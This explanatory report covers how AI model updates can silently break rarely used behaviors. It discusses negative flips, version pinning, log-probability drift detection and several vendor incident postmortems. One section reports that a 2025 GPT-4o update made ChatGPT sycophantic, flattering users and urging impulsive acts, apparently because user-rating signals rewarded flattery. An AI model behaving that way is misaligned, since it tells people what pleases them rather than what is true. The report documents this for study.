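# Detecting when AI model updates silently break rarely used behaviors that people rely on

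## What it means for an update to break a rarely used behavior

Companies update the AI language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many times a year. An update usually improves the answers on average, but it can also make the model worse at a particular task. If few people use the model for that task, or they do so only once a year, months can pass before anyone notices. Software engineers have long tested new versions of ordinary programs for this kind of damage. Language models are harder to test because nobody has a list of everything a model can do, let alone everything people use it for.

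In an invented example, a small freight company uses a model every January to convert its ledgers into a file format that one customs office requires and almost no accounting software can write. The format puts the minus sign of a credit after the amount, where nearly every other format puts it in front. One January the model gets this right. The provider then updates the model several times, and the next January the same prompt produces a file with the minus signs in front. The file opens, the columns line up and the totals are right. But the customs office's software ignores a minus sign in that position and books every credit as a charge, which the company learns when it gets a bill in April.

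### What counts as an update

Here, an update means any change that can alter what users get from a model. The most obvious is a change to the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's answers. A provider can train a new model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers who build on a model can often fine-tune it too.

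An update can also leave the weights as they are and change the software around the model, called its harness. The harness consists of the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's request), the settings, the tools the model can call, and the code that stores and trims long inputs. In July 2026, Android Authority reported, OpenAI cut a context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 372,000 tokens (word fragments) to 272,000 while it was easing the usage limits on GPT-5.6. It had also briefly lowered the model's reasoning effort as part of a test, then restored it. If the freight company's ledgers ran to 300,000 tokens, they would have fitted before the cut but not after it.

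Whether a caller knows that a model's weights have changed depends on the model name it uses. Programs reach a model through an interface called an API and send the model name with each request. A snapshot is a dated or numbered version that the provider presents as fixed. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version without any change by the caller. OpenAI lists both "gpt-5.5" and the snapshot "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Its name "chat-latest" points to whatever fast model ChatGPT currently runs, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a move on 24 June. A name without a date can also be fixed. Anthropic long offered aliases that moved automatically to the most recent snapshot, but its official names have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, and according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each still identifies one fixed version.

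A model's behavior can change greatly while its API name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single API name that the provider could point to a different version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes their work and reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

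Several updates can happen between runs of a yearly task. Suppose the freight company had done its work in December 2025 with OpenAI's snapshot "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". By the following December, OpenAI had released at least six later numbered generations, up to the GPT-6.2 models, which endoflife.date dates to 17 November 2026. The company's second run would therefore test the combined effect of at least six updates.

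### Regressions and negative flips

A regression is something that the old version did acceptably and the new version does not. The term comes from software engineering and is unrelated to statistical regression. Researchers count regressions by running both versions on the same test items. An item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip.

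The negative flip rate has two definitions in the literature, and they give different numbers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define it as the chance that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right:

negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right)

This is the sense that matters to somebody who already relies on the old version, and this report uses the term that way from here on. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses an older definition, which divides the same flips by all test items, including those that the old version got wrong. It compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Both labeled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of the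 images. If half of those differences are negative flips, the rate is 5.2% under the older definition and 6.6% of the images that the first network labeled correctly.

Whether a model still does something "acceptably" depends on the standard used to judge it, so an update can count as a regression under one standard and not under another. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of exact instruction following. The successor scored 3.9 percentage points lower under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under a looser scoring that disregarded surface formatting. A person reading the answers would hardly have noticed a difference, but a customs office's software applies a rule much closer to the strict one.

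The wording of the request matters just as much. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked successive OpenAI models to label online comments as toxic or not. Between two snapshots that had both served under the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo", accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two worked examples. Performance regressed for one combination of model, prompt and harness, and users depend on such combinations, so it makes little sense to say that the model itself got worse at spotting toxic comments.

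### Two meanings of "rare"

This section is about rare requests that often go wrong after an update. People often use "rare failure" to mean a common request that goes wrong once in a great many tries. Both kinds of failure can have the same effect on an average, but they require different work.

Suppose a task that makes up 0.05% of a model's traffic drops from a 95% success rate to 40%, while the success rate of a task that makes up half the traffic falls by 0.055 percentage points. Both changes lower the overall success rate by the same amount. Users of the common task see about one extra failure in 1,800 requests, and retrying often fixes it. Users of the rare task now get more failures than successes. Detecting the drop in the common task takes a very large sample of ordinary requests, whereas a couple of dozen runs of the rare task would reveal the problem there, if somebody knows the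 task exists.

Rarity also depends on whose requests we count. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, a behavior that appears in 0.05% of them is used 50,000 times a day, perhaps by 50,000 different people. For the freight company, the customs file is all it needs from the model that week.

Nor does frequency measure reliance. A rough estimate of what an update costs a user multiplies three things: the number of runs, the rise in the chance of failure, and the cost of each failure. Say that an office polishes 10,000 emails a year with a model, that an update spoils one more in every hundred, and that fixing a spoiled email takes ten cents' worth of somebody's time. The update costs the office ten dollars. If the freight company runs its task once, with a chance of failure that has risen by 55 points and a wrong filing that costs $20,000 in charges and penalties, the expected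 cost is $11,000. (All these figures are invented.)

Most of that difference comes from how much harm a single failure does, which depends on whether the user has a substitute. If a clerk can still produce the customs file by hand, a failure that somebody catches in time takes up an afternoon. If the clerk has left and nobody remembers the format, the failure does far more harm. Many other rare requests, such as limericks about users' cats, matter to nobody. A provider that tried to preserve every odd thing its old model did could never change anything, but it cannot tell from request counts alone which rare behaviors matter.

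### How an average hides the damage

The overall success rate is the average of the success rates on each task, weighted by each task's share of traffic. A change in one task therefore moves the total by its share times the size of the change. For the rare task above:

0.0005 × (40 − 95) = −0.0275 percentage points

If the same update improves everything else by one point, the overall rate rises by 0.97 points instead of 1.00, and the release looks like a clear success.

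A bigger random sample of traffic barely helps. If a tester scores 10,000 random requests on each version, only about five per version will belong to the rare task. If the model succeeds on about 90% of all requests, chance alone moves the difference between the two overall scores by about 0.42 points (one standard error), which is 15 times the drop caused by the broken task. For that drop to reach two standard errors, the tester would need about 9.5 million scored requests per version. Running the rare task itself 20 times on each version would work better, because the old version would succeed about 19 times and the new one about eight.

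Averages also hide losses inside a single test, where gains on some items cancel losses on others. Xu and Wu found benchmarks on which the average rose while up to 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. The losses can fall mostly on one kind of item. In the toxicity study by Ma and colleagues, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of one data set but accounted for 90% of its regressions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a 2026 study of a hosted model's moral verdicts, reports a smaller example, in which one component of the bias halved between June and August while a related component stayed exactly the same. A single summary figure could have missed that change.

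According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July 2026 that the team had focused on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and had missed cases where usage was much higher. He was describing how quickly customers used up their quotas, not wrong answers, but a team that watches only the average and median will overlook a broken rare task for the same reason.

### Why nobody notices

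When the maker of an ordinary software library removes a function, programs that call it crash, and the developer can see from the crash where to look. A model update seldom causes such a crash. Ma and colleagues point out that a silent update changes the model behind an API but not the API's signature (the form of its requests and replies). The freight company's program sends the same request as last year and gets back a reply in the usual form. An error appears only if later software checks the content and rejects it, which the customs office's software did not do.

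The wrong output also tends to look right. In one negative flip that Sheng and Lu show between two generations of the Qwen models, the old version correctly answered 7425 to a school arithmetic problem and the new one answered 2925. In another, the old version wrote a correct one-line formula for counting collisions between cars, and the new version wrote an equally tidy but wrong one. Someone who does not already know the answer cannot tell from the output that it is wrong. Repeating the question may not help, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. In 63.8% of the regressions that Ma and colleagues examined, 20 repeated runs showed no variation.

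How often a task runs also affects how soon anyone notices that an update broke it. People have hundreds of chances to notice a fault in a daily task in the first week, and the provider can see a pattern when several complain at once. With a yearly task, they have only one chance, which may come up to twelve months later. By then the person who wrote the prompt may have moved on, and the provider may no longer serve the version that worked. Even a user who notices the error has little reason to suspect an update made months earlier.

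### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Public argument about such changes began in earnest in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the most widely quoted result, GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits also fell, from 52% to 10%.

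Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test containing only primes cannot distinguish skill from a habit of answering yes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version could do the task: the March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Chen and colleagues then published a revised test that was half composites, on which GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March score may overstate that version's ability, because about two-thirds of the composites in the test's range end in an even digit or a five and are easy to recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

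The programs failed for a simpler reason. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks meant for display on a screen, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the code itself had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behavior and no loss of capability, and the evidence supports them. They also acknowledged that this is little comfort to users, whose working prompts and programs can break either way. All the tasks in the study were easy to run at any time, and researchers happened to run them three months apart. If people run a task only once a year, nobody will make that kind of comparison unless they set out to do so.

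## Documented breakages and how they were found

Much of what outsiders know about damage from updates comes from accounts that AI companies publish after an incident, usually once they can no longer ignore the complaints. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have detailed records. One fault affected everyone who used ChatGPT's main model and lasted about five days, while another lasted a hundred days but affected only people with an unusual software setup.

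### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to everyone who used the model there. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fueled users' anger and urged them into impulsive acts. The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

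OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. The small group seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results instead, and later called that the wrong decision.

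The A/B test probably measured what it was meant to measure, since people often like flattery. But it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI suspects that the same kind of rating had pushed the model toward flattery during training. A test that has the same flaw as the training signal will tend to miss the problems that flaw causes.

After the rollout, OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This fault came to light faster than most because it could show up in almost any conversation.

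### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025

The faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were patchier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context. The second began on 25 August, when the company deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs (AI chips designed by Google), causing errors during text generation. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens.

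Whether a user encountered a fault depended on the model and the week. The wrong setting affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, while the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025).

According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests across its servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and it stayed below one request in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI.

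The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, one person could get bad answers for a day while the next 100 had no trouble. A Vertex customer and a Claude Code user would have given conflicting but accurate accounts of that week.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the damage, according to passages quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they restrict when engineers may look at users' conversations. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It started to investigate in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persisted.

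Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished the rollout to all platforms two weeks later. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the bugs. For 24 days the routing error affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, and complaints about it did not stand out from the usual ones. They became hard to miss around the time when an unrelated change made the error up to 20 times as common. The timing suggests that without that change, the error might have lasted much longer.

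### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code is a program that lets Claude read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. In March and April 2026, its users complained for weeks that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three changes, all in the harness. The models' weights had not changed, and customers who called the models directly through the API noticed nothing.

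**Lower reasoning effort.** On 4 March Anthropic changed Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks, and the company decided to accept that loss. It announced the change in a dialog box and let users switch back.

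People soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, and some had not realized anything had changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained the new default on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) in reply to a complaint. One developer answered that they had learned of it only when the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost about a day's work. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April, after 34 days.

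The second change was meant to save money and time, but it introduced a caching bug that appeared only in some sessions. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reason for each edit is available to Claude on later turns. Processing the whole history again for every request would be slow and expensive, so the servers keep a processed copy, called the prompt cache, and delete it when nobody has used the session for a while. The servers then have to process the whole history again for the next request.

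After a session had been idle for more than an hour, the cached copy was gone, so Anthropic's engineers saw that Claude Code could send less text by removing the old reasoning before the session resumed. It was supposed to do this once and then keep all new reasoning as before. But in the version that Anthropic shipped on 26 March, once a session had passed the idle limit, every later request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest.

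Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to move a program's data to a new database, then returns to the session after a 70-minute lunch. Claude loses the morning's reasoning, as designed. In the afternoon, it works out that one table has to stay where it is because the billing system still reads it. A few turns later, Claude loses that reasoning too. The conversation still shows that Claude left the table alone, but not why, so Claude moves it. If the developer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, the message starts a new turn, and Claude loses even its reasoning about the current step.

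Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, a seemingly separate problem that Anthropic believes had the same cause. Each time Claude Code removed some reasoning, the request no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process more text from scratch.

The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic does not say what share of sessions this was. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests of small pieces of the program, end-to-end tests of the whole program, and everyday use by staff. Even a test that resumed an idle session and checked only the next answer could have missed the bug, because the first deletion was intentional. The tester would have had to wait out the hour, or simulate it,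 and then keep working for several turns.

An internal-only experiment on message queuing and a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning made the bug hard for engineers to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which hid it even from engineers testing the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

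Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the related code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, whose location the engineers already knew, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions in its set of evaluations. It released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The line also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

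Engineers found the damage while investigating the complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt to measure what each one did, this time using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after the release. If enough evaluations are run, one will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic gives neither the name of this one nor the number of runs. Chance is less likely because both models dropped, but the exact size of the loss remains uncertain. The weeks of earlier testing missed the problem because the tests did not include the kind of task that suffered, so running them for longer would not have helped.

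These three changes affected different users at different times, so from outside they looked like one vague decline that came and went. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Its public explanation lagged behind what it knew. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's response to the complaints that Anthropic had lowered the default effort because users had found that Claude consumed too many tokens. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also reported that the company pointed to the effort setting. By then Anthropic had already restored the old setting and fixed the caching bug, but it did not describe the bug in detail until 23 April.

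### A hundred days of slow libraries in Codex

The incident closest to a broken rare task involved Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of Codex with an extra security measure. Before fully starting, the program deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that tell other programs where to find software libraries. According to the message attached to OpenAI's fix, the company had added the measure as a precaution, with no known attack in mind.

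Most users did not need those variables. Those who did ran scientific or GPU software that keeps its libraries in unusual places, as on many university computing clusters. When Codex ran their programs, the programs could not find the fast libraries and often fell back on slow ones without an error message. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch measured a matrix calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* also reports that some work that should have run on a GPU was roughly 100 to 300 times slower. The model itself was as good as before, but its users had to wait longer or their jobs timed out.

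OpenAI had a good chance to find this fault and missed it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how, in October 2025, the company assigned some of its best engineers to spend a week investigating complaints about Codex. They ran evaluations on every version of the program from 0.40 onward, including the faulty 0.43.0, and found no regression, presumably because none of the test tasks needed a library in an unusual place. They also trained statistical models to look for links between users leaving and factors such as program version, operating system and hardware. Those models could not have helped much, because the affected users were a small minority on every version and system.

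A user, johnzfitch, eventually found the cause after noticing that a number of complaints described settings that had disappeared, and matching them to the October change. He or she wrote a short test that anyone could run, which showed that the variable was set in an ordinary terminal but empty inside Codex. The report went to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. OpenAI thanked the user by name in the release notes.

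### Why the rarest cases seldom come to light

Even the Codex fault affected work that people did every day. There are few first-hand accounts of narrower tasks, and most give little detail. *When a Model Upgrade Breaks Production*, by the consultancy Bugni Labs, describes a service that extracts evidence from fraud investigation reports. The service had run for several months on a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After an upgrade that scored better on benchmarks, the model kept less closely to the documents and its structured output got worse. The task is specialized, but the service ran all the time and its owners were watching the results.

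*How a model upgrade silently broke our extraction prompt*, by shaun vd, gives a second-hand account of a breakage at a friend's company. The company had to replace GPT-4o because OpenAI was retiring it, tried a few prompts on GPT-4.1 and saw nothing wrong. But the new model renamed an output field from "urgency" to "urgency_level", and the program that read the output could no longer find it. A customer complained two weeks later. Shaun vd sells testing tools, but the failure is plausible and resembles the formatting marks that stopped programs written by GPT-4 from running in 2023.

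Sometimes users discover a fault through a higher bill. LiteLLM makes software that passes requests on to many companies' models. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two of its versions broke prompt caching, but only for Claude Code sessions that went through one of Amazon Bedrock's interfaces. The answers stayed correct. Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that found a cached copy fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM dates the incident from 4 to 10 July 2026, so it lasted under a week. A company that runs one job a year could not detect a fault this way because it has no daily bills to compare.

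None of these accounts concerns an annual task or a small language, but breakages there may go unreported. The published record favors faults that angered many people, and a fault that affects 40 customers will rarely get a detailed public account. Anthropic wrote in September 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, that it does not usually share so much technical detail and was doing so because of the scope and complexity of the problems.

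Users also need evidence, which they often no longer have. The user who made the complaint had compared months of Claude Code logs, and commented in the Hacker News thread where bcherny replied. According to that user, Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, so the comparison was possible only because the user had kept them. Users who had not changed the setting had "only memories to go off of". For a monthly or yearly task, the log of the last good run would be deleted before the next run started.

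When an update breaks a rarely used behavior, it may also produce too few complaints to notice. Suppose 200 people use a model for a certain yearly filing, an update breaks that use for all of them, and one in 20 complains. The provider receives ten complaints, perhaps spread over several months and each worded differently. By comparison, the Codex team was sorting through more than 100 issues a day during its inquiry in October 2025.

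### Complaints as evidence

Users' complaints led to the discovery of faults in all three cases where a company's tests had looked fine and the damage was patchy. Anthropic credits the April 2026 repairs to people who used the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Willison (2026) described the complaints as "grounded in real problems". Complaints can also lead to quick fixes. In May 2026, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI acknowledged reports that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex and announced the next day that it had found and fixed two faults.

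Some complaints are normal even when a model hasn't changed. If 100,000 people each give a model ten tasks a day and it fails at random on one task in ten, about 1,280 of them will see at least four failures on any given day, and some will reasonably suspect that the model has got worse. In both August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish reports of real damage from the usual variation in feedback.

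Users are also better at noticing a problem than at finding its cause. In April 2026, many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. Axios reported that the company denied this, and two of the three causes turned out to be mistakes. The third, lower reasoning effort, is harder to judge because it saves both users' tokens and the company's computing power, and outsiders cannot check the motive.

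In the log analysis behind the Hacker News thread, a senior director at the chip maker AMD found that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. In reply, bcherny pointed out that Claude Code had recently stopped storing the reasoning in its local logs, which had probably distorted the measurement. But he also listed a real change from 9 February, after which the model set the length of its own reasoning. Anthropic's later account includes nothing before 4 March, so the company has not confirmed any fault in February. Whether the 9 February change made Claude's work worse is still in dispute.

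Users' measurements of the damage need the same care. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is far more than the 3% in Anthropic's post, but Kennedy's figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, while Anthropic's came from one evaluation of one of the three changes. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures compare different models, and the gaps are tiny, so they are poor evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

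In October 2025, Tibo and the Codex team found no fault big enough to explain the complaints. They found only small problems, such as slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the explanation was that people had changed how they used the product. Users were connecting more tools to Codex, and more sessions had become so long that it had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made its work less accurate. A user whose projects had grown since the summer could get worse results from the same software. The team's conclusion was reasonable for most of the complaints it had read, but when the team published it, the fault with the missing libraries had already existed for a month, and it lasted another ten weeks.

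## Pinning a model version and checking that it stays the same

In several of these incidents, users and companies disagreed for weeks about whether anything had changed. API users can avoid part of this problem by pinning the model, which means calling a named snapshot instead of an alias. The weights should then stay the same until the provider retires the snapshot. Some providers guarantee this more firmly than others, but even the firmest guarantee doesn't cover the software and hardware that run the weights.

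### What a pinned name guarantees

Anthropic gives the clearest guarantee, promising not to change the weights or the configuration behind each fixed model ID. In 2025, it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and it recommended using full version names in live products.

OpenAI also offers snapshots to keep a model's behavior consistent, but its names are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists "gpt-6-astra" as both the model's name and its only snapshot, whereas GPT-5.5 has a dated one. Undated names at OpenAI have often been aliases, which the company can move from one snapshot to another. On 13 January 2026, for example, OpenAI moved "gpt-realtime-mini" to a December snapshot and gave customers the dated name of the earlier one in case they still needed it. A customer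 cannot tell from the name "gpt-6-astra" whether OpenAI could move it in the same way.

OpenAI changed which model the alias "chat-latest" points to five times between the alias's release on 5 May and 24 November 2026. It recommends its numbered models for production use. It can be hard to find out afterwards when an alias changed. A developer asked on OpenAI's forum when "gpt-4o" had started to point to its August 2024 snapshot, in a thread titled *Where can I check the model alias updates?* Another user replied with a table that matched aliases to snapshots.

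Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It advises most production apps to use a stable name, such as "gemini-3.6-flash", but it says only that stable models "usually don't change". A name such as "gemini-flash-latest" is an alias. In July 2026, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind an alias. By October it promised that notice only for breaking changes. Google has to judge which changes are breaking, and it cannot know about every unusual behavior its customers rely on, such as where a model puts a minus sign in a customs office's data.

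### Names that began to return a different model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, can change the model behind a name even when the name includes a version number. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" went to a preview model from April 2026. From 31 July they went to a version with the same architecture but new post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model answers). On 10 September DeepSeek retired that version and routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture, and on 17 October it updated V4.1 Flash. A program that sent the same name throughout could have used four different models in under six months. DeepSeek announced each change, but the program's owner had to read the log to find out.

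DeepSeek also planned a bigger switch. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for its larger model, V4 Pro, to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the same plan, citing a notice to API users. Customers had less than four days to prepare. DeepSeek then dropped the plan "in response to user demand" and kept V4 Pro running. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) reports that this happened before the deadline, so the reroute never took effect.

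DeepSeek had justified the plan by saying V4.1 Flash performed better, and on many tasks it did. In DeepSeek's published results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 and V4 Pro scored 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 and V4 Pro scored 42.7, both without tools. Customers who used V4 Pro for its specialist knowledge would probably have got worse answers under the same name, at a lower price.

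Rerouting keeps programs running after a model is retired, which suits people who would be happy with any recent model but works badly for the freight company. On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. The company would see that error in January, before it filed anything.

### What pinning leaves free to change

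The answers from a model ID can change even when the weights behind it stay the same. Anthropic tells customers that it may update the router that assigns requests to servers, the safety classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) and the code that picks each token. It considers such an update the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID starts to behave differently.

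OpenAI's log has several examples of changes made without changing the model's name. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, while keeping the same weights. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how they encoded images that had made both models worse at understanding them. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

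Hardware and software can also affect a model's output, because different chips or programs can round numbers differently. Servers also process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the makeup of the batch can affect the rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities each time. These differences are usually tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and that word then influences the rest of the answer.

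A provider can make a bigger numerical change by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing power. Chauvin and colleagues mention that some providers might do this quietly, or switch to lighter models at busy times, but they do not document a case.

A stricter safety filter could stop a rare task from working. When the filter on Claude Fable 5 declines a request, the service reports the refusal inside an ordinary successful reply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A program that checks only for error codes would count this as a success. If the freight company shipped industrial chemicals and a new filter blocked requests containing their names, the company's program might save an empty file and continue.

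Pinning doesn't freeze the harness either. Customers who call a model directly write their own system prompt and can keep it unchanged, but people who use a chat app or a coding tool depend on its maker to do that. Three times in 2025, people who used xAI's chatbot Grok on X got a version with a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. A harness that customers rent can change too. In October 2026, OpenAI changed its Agents API's default for compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation to make room for more. Customers who wanted the old behavior had to change a setting.

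### Detecting a change from log probabilities

Running a benchmark regularly is one way to check that a service has stayed the same, but it gets expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that checks a model every hour for 14 cents a year.

The method relies on log probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. If the probability that an answer starts with "Hello" falls from 62% to 58%, most answers will still start with "Hello" and a reader would notice nothing unusual, but the log probabilities will show the change.

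Chauvin and colleagues send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply along with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They do this ten times, and ten times again at a later date. Because the numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, they can't simply check whether the two sets are identical. Instead they average each token's log probability within each set, take the size of the difference between the two averages, and average those differences over all n tokens:

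S = (1/n) × sum over tokens of |average before − average after|

If a token misses the top list in one of the replies, they fill in the lowest value on that reply's list.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first set and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is 0.14. To find out whether chance could explain that, the tester runs a permutation test, which repeatedly splits all 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S each time. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has very probably changed.

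Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each. They fine-tuned some copies on 1 to 512 real conversations, one conversation per training step. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to the weights.

They scored each method by the chance that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915. A test that repeatedly asked 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. The uncertainty ranges of these two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be much more accurate overall, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It also reliably detected when about one in a thousand of a model's weights had been deleted,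 while the algebra test did so only when one in sixteen had been deleted.

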